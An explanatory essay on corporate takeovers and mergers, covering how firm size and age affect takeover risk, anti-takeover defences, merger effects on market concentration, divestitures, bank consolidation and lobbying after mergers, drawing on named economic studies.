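Medium-sized firms faced the highest risk of takeover in Tunyi (2019), *Firm size, market conditions and takeover likelihood*, which studied 3,105 listed British firms and 1,396 bids between 1987 and 2016. Bidders were much less interested in the smallest fifth of firms, perhaps because buying one brings too little to justify the fixed costs of a deal. Firms in the largest fifth were 1.1 percentage points less likely to receive a bid in a given year than those in the middle fifth, compared with an average chance of about 4 percent for all firms. Buyers took on larger targets when credit was cheap and share prices were rising.

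This hump may explain why earlier studies disagreed about how takeover risk varies with size. The risk falls with size in a sample of only large firms, but it can rise with size in a sample that includes many small ones. The largest fifth of Tunyi's sample contained more than 200 firms in an average year, so the result provides little evidence about the few at the very top.

Older firms are also somewhat less likely to be taken over. Loderer and Waelchli (2013), in *The End of the Corporate Life Cycle*, followed 10,219 American listed firms from 1978 to 2009, excluding utilities, financial companies and firms in their first years on the stock market. They found that the risk fell with age, although they had expected it to rise as firms ran out of ways to grow.

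| Yearly risk | Age 5 | Age 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 4.77% | 3.85% |
| Financial failure | 2.66% | 1.99% |
| Either | 7.43% | 5.84% |

*The mortality of companies* reported that exit rates hardly change with age. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because both combined rates in the table fall within the range the earlier study estimated, and such a gradual decline is easy to miss. Even with this decline, Loderer and Waelchli estimate that only about 30 percent of firms that reach age 20 are still independent at 40.

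Loderer and Waelchli think that failure becomes rarer as firms age because firms learn and lenders get to know them. They think takeovers become rarer because a buyer can add little to an old firm that has stopped looking for new markets and become efficient in its existing ones. They compare such firms to makers of buggy whips, and their examples from 2009 include Coca-Cola, McDonald's and Procter & Gamble. Once they allow for this group, age no longer affects takeover risk.

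Their other findings fit poorly with both Manne's and Jensen's theories. Buyers were more likely to choose firms with high profits and strong recent share returns, although slow sales growth also raised the risk of takeover. The share returns are weak evidence because prices often rise when investors suspect a bid, but such suspicion doesn't raise profits. Jensen wanted takeovers to shrink older firms that kept investing despite poor growth prospects, but these firms faced no extra risk of takeover. When a whole industry was in distress, older firms became more likely to fail and apparently even less attractive to buyers.

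Loderer and Waelchli found no relation between size and takeover risk in the American data, but they tested only for a steady rise or fall. Their test could miss a risk that rises and then falls with size, as it did in Britain.

### How managers refuse a bid

Managers who want their firm to stay independent can also make it harder to buy. The best-known defence is the poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set level. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $50 each and a bidder holds 20 of them. If the other shareholders buy one new share at $25 for each share they hold, there will be 180 shares worth about $39 each. The bidder's stake falls from 20 percent to 11 percent, and its value falls from $1,000 to about $778.

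The Delaware Supreme Court accepted poison pills in 1985. Almost any American company can now adopt one quickly, even after a bid arrives, so a company without a pill still has what Loderer and Waelchli call a "shadow pill". But the board can also cancel a pill, so a bidder can ask shareholders to elect new directors who will cancel it.

A staggered board slows a bidder trying to take control by replacing the directors. Typically only a third of them face election each year, so the bidder has to win two annual votes to get a majority. During the wait, the bidder's financing may fall through or the target may find another buyer.

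Shares with extra votes can keep bidders out permanently. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of those 10 carries ten votes while the other 90 carry one each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 percent. A bidder who bought every other share still could not replace the board.

Between 1990 and 2009, more than 90 percent of the American firms for which Loderer and Waelchli had data had a poison pill or advance authority to issue the type of shares pills commonly use. Almost 60 percent had staggered boards, and about 10 percent had more than one class of shares.

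Researchers disagree about how many takeovers these defences prevent. Robert Comment and William Schwert concluded in 1995 that poison pills and state anti-takeover laws helped targets bargain for a higher price but did not systematically deter bids. Other research found that defences lowered the risk of acquisition in a firm's first five years on the stock market. Defences cannot explain why older firms are less likely to be acquired, since these firms were less likely to have pills or staggered boards, though more likely to have shares with extra votes. Defences probably explain little of the pattern in Britain either, because the City Code on Takeovers discourages boards from frustrating a bid without their shareholders' approval.

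### Who can remove the managers of a giant

The very largest firms face little takeover pressure while they remain the largest, even without formal defences. In Tunyi's data the median buyer had about 2.5 times the market value of its target, and hardly any company is that much larger than one of these firms. Competition authorities are also more likely to examine a deal between two very large firms.

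The long-run records fit this. Buyers acquired a smaller share of the original S&P 500 companies each year than of listed companies in general, and a smaller share still of Hannah's giants of 1912, about 0.6 percent a year. Most of the acquired giants had already fallen behind the market, so giants tend to be taken over late.

Jensen named three other forces that can correct a badly run company: its own board, the market for its products, and the legal and political system. In 1993, according to ProMarket, he complained that boards and other internal controls "react too late". Shareholders can elect new directors, but they cannot outvote a founder who holds most of the votes.

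Jensen expected competition for customers to remove excess capacity eventually, but at a high and unnecessary cost. Lenders can force a change once a company misses its payments, but a large, profitable company with little debt may never miss one. If its founder also controls the votes, only competitors, courts and governments can put much pressure on the people who run it.

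## Whether exit by merger concentrates resources

If only competitors, courts and governments can put much pressure on the largest firms, it matters whether mergers leave those firms with fewer competitors. A sale to a rival usually concentrates a market more than a closure would, but the result depends on who buys. Buyers also sell or lose much of what they acquire. In the United States, mergers seem to account for about a third of the rise in concentration within industries since the early 1980s.

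### The arithmetic of an exit

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, take each firm's percentage share of a market, square it, and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero. When two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by

(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

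Suppose that ten firms have 10 percent of a market each, so the index is 10 × 10² = 1,000. One of them exits.

| What happens to the firm | Index afterwards |
|---|---|
| It closes, and the other nine share its customers equally | 1,111 |
| One of the nine buys it | 1,200 |
| An entrant takes over all its customers | 1,000 |
| A company from outside the market buys it | 1,000 |

A closure also concentrates the market, because customers have fewer firms to choose from. The purchase concentrates it more, because all the target's customers go to one firm. If the target would have closed without a buyer, the purchase leaves the index only 89 points higher than the closure would have.

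The gap can grow much wider as exits accumulate. After five closures, the five remaining firms have 20 percent each and the index is 2,000. If one firm instead buys the five that exit, it ends up with 60 percent, the other four have 10 percent each, and the index is 4,000. But if five firms each buy one, the result is the same as after the closures. We can therefore infer little about concentration from the number of mergers unless we also know how the purchases are spread among buyers.

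A sale can even concentrate a market less than a closure would. In a market with firms of unequal size and a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,000, if a firm with 10 percent of the market closes and the others gain its customers in proportion to their size, the index rises by 111. Selling the firm to a rival with *a* percent of the market raises the index by 20*a*, which is less than 111 if *a* is below about 5.6.

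Large firms do most of the buying, though, which tends to make the results more concentrated. *Bankruptcy Risk Model and Empirical Tests* (Podobnik, Horvatic and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple model of this, in which one new firm appears at each step. The new firm stays independent with probability *p*, and otherwise an existing firm takes it over. A firm with twice the assets of another is twice as likely to be the buyer. In the long run, the firm ranked *r* by size has assets proportional to 1/*r*^(1−*p*). The hundredth-largest firm is therefore a tenth the size of the largest if half the newcomers stay independent, and about a hundredth the size if only 1 percent do. Mergers between established firms slowly make the sizes even more unequal.

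The model is only an illustration. Podobnik and colleagues had to set *p* at 0.01 to match the data on bankrupt firms, although they cite evidence from venture capital that about half of new firms stay independent.

### Whether the buyer keeps the customers

The worked example assumes that the market stays the same size, that no firms enter except those in the table, and that the buyer keeps all the target's customers. The last assumption matters most. Acquirers in Maksimovic and colleagues' sample kept 54 percent of their targets' plants for three years. If a buyer in the ten-firm market kept 54 percent of the target's customers and the other eight firms shared the rest, the index would be 1,132 instead of 1,200. If it kept only a ninth of them, the index would be the same as if the target had closed.

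In the short run, buyers seem to keep most of the revenue of the firms they acquire. Levonyan and Mengano (2022), in *Mergers and Market Power*, compared the revenue of American acquirers with what their earlier growth would have predicted. The extra revenue after a deal roughly matched the target's revenue. For example, American Airlines and US Airways had combined revenue of $40.5 billion before their 2013 merger, and the merged airline took in $42.6 billion in 2014.

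Over longer periods, acquired businesses often shrink. Dennis Mueller found in *Mergers and Market Share* (1985) that acquired American manufacturers lost market share compared with similar firms that stayed independent. Firms formed in the American merger wave of the 1890s and 1900s had larger shares to lose. According to Brookings, the wave created scores of firms with more than 40 percent of their markets. The largest, U.S. Steel, made about two-thirds of the country's steel when it was founded in 1901 and less than half by the early 1920s. Its contribution to the concentration index fell from more than 4,300 to about 2,100 without any sale or break-up, though the growth of its rivals offset part of the decline in the index.

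### When competition law would object

Merger control limits how much of a single market one company can acquire. The guidelines that American competition authorities published in 2023 treat a merger between competitors as presumptively illegal if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, by more than 100, to above 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). According to the law firm Cravath, a merger is also presumed illegal if the merged firm would have more than 30 percent of the market and the index would rise by more than 100. Companies can try to rebut either presumption.

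In the ten-firm market, a single buyer's first purchase raises the index to 1,200. Its second raises the index to 1,600 and gives the buyer a share of exactly 30 percent. Neither deal meets either test. A third purchase would meet both, raising the index to 2,200 and the buyer's share to 40 percent. If the firms instead merge in separate pairs, four mergers can go through before the fifth meets the index test by raising the index to 2,000.

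The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the thresholds at a level of 2,500 and a rise of more than 200. Under those thresholds, a single buyer could have made three purchases without meeting the test, and all five pairs could have merged. Small differences in the rules can therefore determine whether a market has five firms or six.

### One market and the whole economy

The index measures concentration in one market. Aggregate concentration, the share of a whole economy's assets, sales or jobs that its largest firms hold, can move differently. When the cigarette maker Philip Morris bought General Foods, smokers and shoppers had as many brands to choose from as before, but one board now controlled both companies.

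Suppose a country has ten towns of equal size, each with two independent grocers that split the local trade. The index is 5,000 in every town and 500 for the country as a whole, where each of the twenty grocers has 5 percent. A chain then arrives, in one of two ways:

- It buys one grocer in each town. The index in each town stays at 5,000, but the national index jumps to 2,750, because the chain now has half the country's trade.
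- It opens a new shop in each town and takes a third of the trade, equally from the two local grocers. The index in each town falls to 3,333, while the national index rises to about 1,333.

In both cases a large company gains resources, and in the second case shoppers also gain a choice. The local figure matters more for prices, while the national figure matters more for how much one group of managers controls. A competition authority that examined each town separately would find no reason to object to either case.

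### Acquisitions that come apart

Companies can also reverse an acquisition through a divestiture, either by selling the business to another company or by spinning it off, which gives their own shareholders the shares of a new, independent company. Undoing a merger between firms with market shares *a* and *b* lowers the index by the same 2*ab* that the merger added, if those market shares have not changed. A sale to another large firm may only move the concentration elsewhere.

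David Ravenscraft and F. M. Scherer studied thousands of American acquisitions from the 1950s to the 1970s in *Mergers, Sell-Offs, and Economic Efficiency* (1987). They estimated that companies later sold about a third of what they had bought. These businesses had usually become much less profitable in the years before the sale.

In *The Success of Acquisitions* (1992), Steven Kaplan and Michael Weisbach followed 271 large acquisitions that American companies completed between 1971 and 1982. The buyers had divested almost 44 percent of the targets by the end of 1989. Of the divested acquisitions they could classify, Kaplan and Weisbach judged between 34 and 50 percent to be failures, and in many of the others the buyer sold the business for more than it had paid.

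Kaplan and Weisbach found that buyers were almost four times as likely to divest a target in an unrelated business as one in a related business. Purchases of competitors are related deals and raise concentration within a market, while purchases in unrelated businesses raise only aggregate concentration. The finding therefore suggests that divestiture does more to reverse aggregate concentration than to restore competition in particular markets.

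Several of the original S&P 500 companies left their acquirers in this way. In 2003, when Siegel and Schwartz's records end, General Foods and National Dairy Products were part of Philip Morris. Philip Morris, by then renamed Altria, spun off its whole food business as Kraft Foods in 2007. Kraft split in two in 2012, and one of the resulting companies merged with Heinz in 2015. The General Foods and National Dairy brands had left the tobacco company, though neither firm became independent again.

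General Electric (GE), which had bought and built businesses in dozens of industries over more than a century, announced in November 2021 that it would split into three companies. It spun off its medical-equipment business in January 2023 and its energy business, GE Vernova, in April 2024. The remaining company, now called GE Aerospace, makes aircraft engines. The three businesses did not compete with each other, so the split did not change concentration within their markets, but it put three boards in charge of what one had controlled. The resources did not shrink, since by the end of 2025 the three companies were together worth more than three times what GE had been worth when it announced the split.

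When a government breaks up a company, later mergers can undo much of the break-up. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system until January 1, 1984, when it gave up its local networks to settle an antitrust case. Seven regional companies took over those networks, and AT&T kept its long-distance and equipment businesses. One of the seven, Southwestern Bell, later called SBC, bought three of the others: Pacific Telesis in 1997, Ameritech in 1999 and BellSouth in 2006. It also bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name. Bell Atlantic bought NYNEX in 1997 and became Verizon in 2000, after merging with GTE, another telephone company. Qwest bought the last of the seven, US West, in 2000.

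By the end of 2006, three companies owned what eight had owned in 1984. If the eight had been of equal size, a concentration index for the old telephone system would have dropped from 10,000 to 1,250 at the break-up and climbed back to about 4,700. This index measures control of the old system, not competition for customers. The regional companies had served different states, so the mergers left most households with the same number of local telephone companies as before. Mobile and cable companies also gave many households an alternative that had not existed in 1984.

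### What mergers add within industries

To find the net effect of purchases and divestitures, researchers need to know who owned each business at the start and end of a period. Barkai, Karger and Loring (2024), in *M&A and the Rise of Concentration*, used US Census records of individual workplaces from 1982 to 2012. They measured concentration as the share of sales that the four largest firms have in an industry, and separated the effect of mergers in three steps:

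1. Take each workplace's sales in a given year, such as 2002.
2. Assign the workplace to the firm that owned it five years later, in 2007.
3. Calculate the four largest firms' share of the 2002 sales again, with the 2007 owners.

The contribution of mergers is the change in that share. If the four largest firms had 50 percent of an industry's sales in 2002, and one of them had bought a firm with 5 percent by 2007, mergers contributed 5 percentage points, however fast the combined firm grew. Businesses that the largest firms sell or spin off count as negative contributions. Barkai and colleagues found some such cases, but acquisitions far outweighed them.

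The average four-firm share across industries, weighted by sales, rose by 9.1 percentage points in thirty years, and mergers contributed 4.0 points, or 44 percent. That percentage is somewhat too high because the economy shifted towards services, the least concentrated sector, which held down the total rise but not the contribution of mergers. Excluding this shift, mergers account for 32 to 33 percent of the rise.

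The share of the rise in concentration that comes from mergers varies greatly between sectors. In manufacturing, where concentration rose least, mergers accounted for 6.0 of the 7.6 points. Retail concentration rose by 23.7 points, the most of any sector, but mergers contributed no more than a quarter of that. The rest came from large retailers growing faster than others and from the entry and exit of firms.

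These preliminary results do not show how concentrated industries would have been without mergers. Some targets would have closed, which would also have raised concentration, and others might have grown into serious rivals. The method also undercounts deals in which a firm buys a competitor, closes its factory and takes over its customers. A workplace that shuts within the five years stays with its original owner in the calculation, so the buyer's gain appears as ordinary growth.

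Levonyan and Mengano attribute much more to mergers. In their data on listed American companies, the revenue that acquirers gained through deals is large enough to account for the whole rise in concentration. But their database lacks the target's revenue for most deals, so they estimated it from the price and other details. In deals where both price and revenue are known, the price and the size of the stake explain only 56 percent of the variation in revenue. The Census records are more reliable on this point because they contain each workplace's actual sales before and after it changed owners, and they also cover private firms.

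### The British dispute

An older argument about Britain relied on a similar method. The hundred largest manufacturers' share of British manufacturing output rose from about 22 percent in 1949 to about 41 percent in 1968, according to S. J. Prais's *The Evolution of Giant Firms in Britain* (1976). Leslie Hannah and the economist John Kay studied how much of such increases came from mergers. *The Recent Experience*, a chapter of their book *Concentration in Modern Industry* (1977), describes the British merger wave of the 1960s as the largest since the 1920s. It peaked between 1967 and 1969, when three big electrical companies, GEC, AEI and English Electric, merged, and British Motor Corporation joined Leyland.

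Hannah and Kay took the market values of listed companies at the start of a period, added together the values of those that later merged, and recalculated concentration. They concluded that mergers were the main cause of rising concentration in the 1920s and accounted for essentially all of the increase between 1957 and 1969.

By this method, mergers can account for more than the whole increase. Suppose the index rises from 1,000 to 1,150 and mergers add 200 points. Growth within firms must then have lowered the index by 50 points, because smaller firms grew faster than large ones. Mergers therefore account for 133 percent of the rise.

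The economist Peter Hart objected that a study limited to listed companies, which are mostly large, exaggerates the part played by mergers because it leaves out many of the small firms whose growth, entry and failure also affect concentration. The estimate also depends on when market shares are measured. If a buyer with 20 percent of a market takes over a firm with 5 percent, the merger adds 200 points. If the acquired business then doubles its share, using its final size would give 400, and it is unclear whether the extra 200 came from the merger or from later growth.

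Prais gave more weight to chance. If every year half the firms in a large market grow by 10 percent and half shrink by 10 percent, at random and regardless of size, the average firm stays the same size, but the average squared size rises by 1 percent a year, since (1.1² + 0.9²) / 2 = 1.01. After fifty years the index is about 64 percent higher, although no firms have merged and none was better run than the others. Chance probably raised British concentration somewhat, but it works slowly and does not easily explain a near doubling in nineteen years that included a merger boom. Hannah and Kay were probably right that mergers were the main cause in the 1960s, even if their figures were too high.

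### A century of American data

The longest record for the American economy as a whole comes from tax statistics. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, used them to estimate the largest corporations' share of all corporate assets, sales and profits between 1918 and 2018. The largest 1 percent held 70 percent of corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. The share of the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent.

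| Share of assets held by the largest 1 percent of corporations in each sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Finance | 66% | 82% | 96% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

The largest 1 percent of American corporations grew from about 4,600 companies in 1930 to about 58,000 in 2010, as the total number of corporations rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million. To check whether this growth explained the trend, Kwon and colleagues also followed a fixed number of businesses, such as the largest 5,000, and found a similar rise.

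The concentration of jobs rose much less than the concentration of assets. The largest 1 percent of firms by employment had 55 percent of all jobs in 1979 and about 60 percent in the 2010s. A large firm today therefore controls far more property and sales per worker than its predecessor did, so employee counts understate its growth.

Competition can increase in individual markets despite the rise in aggregate concentration, because large firms can expand into more places and products, as in the example of the ten towns. Kwon and colleagues cite several studies that find this in recent American data, and they make no claim about market power.

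The published paper leaves the cause of the trend open. In an earlier version, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022) argued that the cause was economies of scale, meaning that large volumes became cheaper to produce relative to small ones. Concentration rose most in industries that put more of their investment into research and computing, which cost a lot at the start but can serve any number of customers. The timing also fits this explanation, as concentration among restaurants began to rise in the 1960s, when the big chains emerged. Industries that became more concentrated also tended to grow faster, which would be surprising if their largest firms had mainly been restricting output to raise prices.

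Neither version separates mergers from growth within firms. Scale and mergers are compatible explanations, since a firm that would benefit from being larger can build new plants or buy a rival's. Barkai and colleagues' results suggest that after 1982 manufacturers grew mostly by buying and retailers mostly by building.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of merger policy. Kwon and colleagues found no significant relationship between economy-wide concentration and either the number of antitrust cases the Justice Department filed or the budget of its antitrust division. Comanor (2020) argues in *The Antitrust Revolution* that concentration in major industries rose sharply because the authorities began routinely approving large mergers between competitors in the early 1980s, and that consumers gained little in lower prices.

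The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Comanor writes about competitors in the same industry, while the tax statistics are too broad to show how a policy change affects a particular market. But looser policy since the 1980s cannot explain why manufacturing was already becoming more concentrated in the 1930s and 1940s.

Aggregate concentration rose for a hundred years despite exits of every kind. Closures free customers and assets, but the largest remaining firms can take them over as easily as newcomers can.

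### Banks

Mergers and failures are unusually easy to compare in banking because regulators count them separately. According to the FDIC, the United States had 17,901 insured banks and savings institutions at the end of 1984 and 4,487 at the end of 2024. A little over 3,000 failed in those forty years, most of them in the late 1980s and early 1990s or after the crisis of 2008. That is less than a quarter of the net decline of about 13,400, and a smaller share of all the banks that disappeared, because thousands of new ones opened in the meantime. Nearly all the others that disappeared merged into other banks.

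Mergers account for an even larger share of exits in quiet years. The number of institutions fell by 2,022 between the end of 2014 and the end of 2024, but only 36 failed. Counting failures separately understates the role of acquisition, because a healthy bank usually takes over a failed bank's deposits.

Changes in the law explain much of the timing of concentration in banking. For most of the twentieth century, federal and state rules restricted US banks from operating across state lines, and Kwon and colleagues observe that concentration rose when governments lifted these limits. Britain had no such barrier, and Hannah and Kay noted in *Concentration and Public Policy* (1977) that consolidation through acquisition was largely complete in British banking before it was in manufacturing.

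American bank mergers also show that national concentration can rise without much change in local concentration. David Wheelock, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found in *Banking Industry Consolidation and Market Structure* (2011) that the ten largest banks had come to hold nearly half of all deposits, while the average concentration of local banking markets had hardly changed, even during the financial crisis. Many of the mergers joined banks from different places, and competition authorities judged them mainly by their effect on local markets.

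## Whether the death of firms limits their power

A common reason for not worrying about large companies is that none of them lasts. The argument has four steps:

1. Large firms gain power over markets and politics.
2. Every firm eventually dies.
3. A firm's power dies with it.
4. Therefore no firm's power lasts.

The argument fails in this form because most large firms that exit are bought, and much of their power passes to the buyer. A better version relies on competition, which weakens most large firms before anyone buys them. But this works only while their competitors stay independent, which depends partly on merger law.

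### Trees in the forest

In *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, the economist Alfred Marshall compared firms to trees. A few saplings survive in the shade of older trees. These get more light as they grow and seem likely to grow forever, but "sooner or later age tells on them all."

Marshall needed this limit because he thought that success in business leads to more success. A growing firm borrows more easily, attracts better staff and can afford more specialized machines. If its founder kept his full energy for a hundred years, Marshall wrote, he and one or two others like him would divide the whole industry between them. Firms do not get that far, because founders age and die and their successors usually have less energy and talent.

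A joint-stock company has shareholders and can hire new managers, so it does not depend on one person's lifespan. According to Hannah, by the 1910 edition Marshall had put the rule about ageing in the past tense and added that vast joint-stock companies "often stagnate, but do not readily die."

Hannah's figures support the change. When Marshall began writing, half of all English joint-stock companies disappeared within about seven years. The industrial giants of 1912 took about twelve times as long to lose half their number, and 33 years to lose the first quarter. At that rate, a giant's death might not end its power within a person's lifetime. Marshall still expected such companies to become less flexible, which would let smaller rivals compete with them.

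In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter used the term "creative destruction" for the way competition from new products and methods continually destroys old ones. A new technology can threaten a firm's existence as well as its profit margin, so a monopoly is safe only until someone makes its product obsolete. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), Luigi Zingales gives the example of Blockbuster, whose network of video rental shops kept competitors out until people could rent films over the internet. Schumpeter thought large firms would produce much of the innovation themselves, and he did not expect them to disappear in general.

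A firm can escape both ageing and competition for a long time if it can buy its rivals and influence the government. The East India Company received a 15-year monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. When Parliament later chartered a competitor, some of the company's stockholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and the government renewed the monopoly. The last part of it, the tea trade, ended in 1833, which Zingales points out was 233 years after the original grant.

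### What each exit does to different kinds of power

Whether power dies with a firm depends on the kind of power and the type of exit.

| Kind of power | Sale to a competitor | Reorganization in bankruptcy | Piecemeal liquidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | Passes to the buyer, which may lose some of it | Continues, often reduced | Goes to the remaining firms and to entrants |
| Control by the present managers | Usually ends within a few years | May continue under new owners | Ends |
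| Lobbying capacity | Joins the buyer's | Weakens while the firm's survival is in doubt | Ends, though lobbyists find other clients |
| Patents and data | Join the buyer's | Continue | New owners buy them |
| Shareholders' wealth | Becomes cash or shares in the buyer | Mostly lost | Lost if the firm is insolvent |

Patents can keep their power after a liquidation, because they give any owner the same right to exclude competitors. After the Canadian telecoms company Nortel went bankrupt, a group of companies that included Apple and Microsoft paid $4.5 billion in 2011 for about 6,000 of its patents and patent applications. Data can become more powerful when it is sold. Zingales notes that Facebook's and Instagram's data are probably worth more together than apart, because their owner can combine and compare them.

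Shareholders often keep all their wealth when a firm is sold, and a takeover premium can increase it. They may also find it easier to use that wealth in politics after the sale. Zingales observes that rich individuals play a large part in funding American election campaigns, while corporations avoid taking sides for fear of offending half their customers. A founder who sells for cash no longer has to worry about offending the firm's customers.

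### Lobbying after mergers

*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) examines how political spending changes when American companies merge. It combines records of mergers between 1999 and 2017 with federal lobbying reports and the contributions of political action committees (PACs), the funds through which companies support candidates.

A merged firm normally spends more on lobbying than either of its parts did, so Cowgill and colleagues treated firms that eventually merged as a single unit even before the merger. If two firms each spent $100,000 per half-year before merging, and the merged firm spent $270,000, the study would count an increase of $70,000.

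Cowgill and colleagues estimated the effect in two ways. First, they compared merging firms' spending before and after mergers with other firms' spending over the same years, allowing for revenue, industry trends and each firm's habits in election years. But something else, such as new foreign competition, might cause firms both to merge and to lobby. Their second method therefore relies on mergers coming in waves. They predicted each bundle's mergers from the number of deals in the industries where it had originally earned its revenue, and measured how spending changed with these predicted mergers.

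| Average effect of one merger | Before-and-after comparison | Merger waves |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying per half-year | $69,000 to $74,000 more | $142,000 to $179,000 more |
| PAC contributions per half-year | about $4,000 more | $9,000 to $11,000 more |
| Chance of having started in-house lobbying | 1.5 points higher | about 7 points higher |
| Chance of having started a PAC | about 1.7 points higher | about 4.5 points higher |

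The results for lobbying are statistically much stronger than those for PAC contributions. Cowgill and colleagues estimate the increase in lobbying at 15 to 35 percent of what merging firms spend on it. The increase would be 21 to 54 percent of the average they list for firms that merged, $334,000 per half-year, so the percentage depends on how one calculates the average. The change also tends to last. Firms that set up an in-house lobbying team lobbied in 87 percent of the remaining half-years.

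Their explanation is that competition takes away part of the benefit firms get from a favourable rule. In their model, *A* is the size of the market and *R* is help from regulation, such as a tariff on competing imports. Two equal firms earn (*A* + *R* − 1)²/9 each, and a monopoly earns (*A* + *R* − 1)²/4. If *A* is 11 and *R* is 0, each of the two firms earns 11.1 and a monopoly earns 25. Raising *R* to 1 adds 2.3 to each competitor's profit and 5.25 to the monopoly's. If the rule costs 3 to obtain, neither competitor will pay for it alone, but a merged firm will.

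The two competitors could also share the cost, for instance through a trade association, though each would prefer the other to pay. In the data, trade associations also lobbied more after mergers in their industries.

Lobbying spending rose most after mergers within an industry, as the model would suggest. The estimated increase was about $83,000 per half-year when all the firms in a bundle were in the same industry, and about $8,000 less for each additional industry. Companies with above-median revenue increased their lobbying by about $66,000 per merger, while the estimate for smaller companies was $16,000 and could be due to chance.

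Cowgill and colleagues considered whether firms were lobbying to get their mergers approved, but found little increase in lobbying in the six months before a deal. Merged firms also did not seem to be defending themselves against new political attacks, since they did not talk more about political risk in their calls with investors.

*Testing Political Antitrust* (McCarty and Shahshahani 2023) found no strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying. The study compares whole industries, which differ in many ways besides mergers, so this result and the merger finding could both be correct. The sums are also tiny for companies of this size. The bundles that merged had average revenue of about $3 billion per half-year, and $179,000 is 0.006 percent of that. Higher spending also does not show that the firms got what they wanted.

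### Money and political power

Zingales thinks that a small lobbying budget doesn't show that a company has little influence. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02 percent of its revenue, but he argues that we should judge a company's influence by its results. For example, the bank Citicorp and the insurer Travelers merged in 1998, when the law barred such mergers. The companies went ahead after talking to regulators, and Congress changed the law the next year. He also cites research that found regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied.

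Neither example proves that influence was the cause. The House passed its version of the banking bill 343 to 86, and many who voted for it may have thought the old rule was outdated. Banks that lobby may also differ from other banks in ways that make enforcement less likely.

Zingales argues more broadly that money buys political power, which then brings in more money. He calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence. A firm with more market power has more money to spend on politics, and a stronger reason to spend it because it has more to lose from a hostile government. If he is right, an acquisition could start the circle or speed it up by increasing the buyer's market power.

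But Zingales's theory also gives some support to the idea that firms' mortality limits their power. Cash bribes are illegal and fairly rare in the United States, so firms often influence officials through the unspoken prospect of a well-paid job later. That works only if officials expect the firm to survive, so a firm can lose influence well before it fails. Zingales writes that during the financial crisis, Citigroup's offers were not very credible because the bank might have failed, while JPMorgan's were credible.

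The risk of disappearing probably does little to restrain a large, healthy firm. At the exit rate of Hannah's 1912 firms, about 0.8 percent a year, 96 of every 100 would still be independent five years later, so an official planning a career move to one of them can reasonably ignore the risk.

### Replies in defence of the argument

Defenders of the argument can point out that acquisition ends the power of particular people. Most of a target's top managers leave within five years, so a sale can remove entrenched executives as effectively as a closure. But their authority passes to the buyer's managers, who now run both businesses.

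Buyers also tend to overpay, which makes acquisitions an expensive way to accumulate power. In *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz (2005) estimated that American acquirers' shareholders lost 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions between 1998 and 2001, or $240 billion in total. Some of what a buyer's shareholders lose goes to the target's shareholders. A buyer that borrows heavily to overpay may later go bankrupt, but if it survives, a factory it acquired gives it the same market share whatever the price.

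More importantly, decline usually comes before the sale. Relative to the stock market, the 48 of Hannah's giants that disappeared had shrunk, on average, to 60 percent of their 1912 size by the time they exited, while the 52 survivors had doubled. The true decline was probably steeper, because the prices buyers paid usually included a premium. Most buyers therefore acquired less power than the firm once had.

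If this reply is right, a firm's power still rarely lasts, but its death is a much less important reason. U.S. Steel lost a large part of its market without exiting, and the patents and lobbying operations of acquired firms can outlive them. In most of Hannah's cases, giants lost power because they failed to keep up with other firms.

Entrants can overtake even a firm that has bought many competitors. The world's hundred largest industrial firms in 1995 included 40 American and 21 Japanese firms. Of these, 31 of the American firms and all of the Japanese firms were absent from Hannah's 1912 list. In November 2025, a federal judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s claim that Facebook's owner, Meta, held an illegal monopoly after buying Instagram and WhatsApp, partly because TikTok had become a serious competitor.

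However, TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a large Chinese company that could pay for its expansion, and few start-ups have such a wealthy parent. Zingales also reports that new firms made up 14 percent of American firms each year in the late 1980s but less than 10 percent in 2014. If large firms can buy the most promising newcomers early, fewer will grow into rivals.

### What merger control has to do

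When a large firm is sold rather than closed, merger control has to determine which buyers may acquire its market share. American business history also suggests that law has limited corporate power more than the death of firms has. Zingales credits legal reforms with limiting the power of the late nineteenth century's industrial giants. These reforms included a 1907 ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates and the Clayton Act of 1914, which strengthened competition law.

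Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits an acquisition if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly." The word "may" matters, because it allows the government to stop a merger before any harm occurs. A typical case goes through these stages:

1. The companies notify the FTC and the Justice Department of any deal above a certain size and wait, usually for 30 days.
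2. If the deal raises concerns, one of the two agencies demands more documents, in what lawyers call a second request.
3. To block the deal, the agency must persuade a court. It defines the market affected, meaning a product and an area, and usually starts by showing that the merger would make that market much more concentrated.
4. The companies can respond that the figures are misleading, for example because new competitors could easily enter. The agency must then prove that the merger is still likely to harm competition.

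Most deals do not go past the first stage of review. According to Cowgill and colleagues, the agencies made second requests in 2.2 to 3.9 percent of notified transactions each year between 2010 and 2019.

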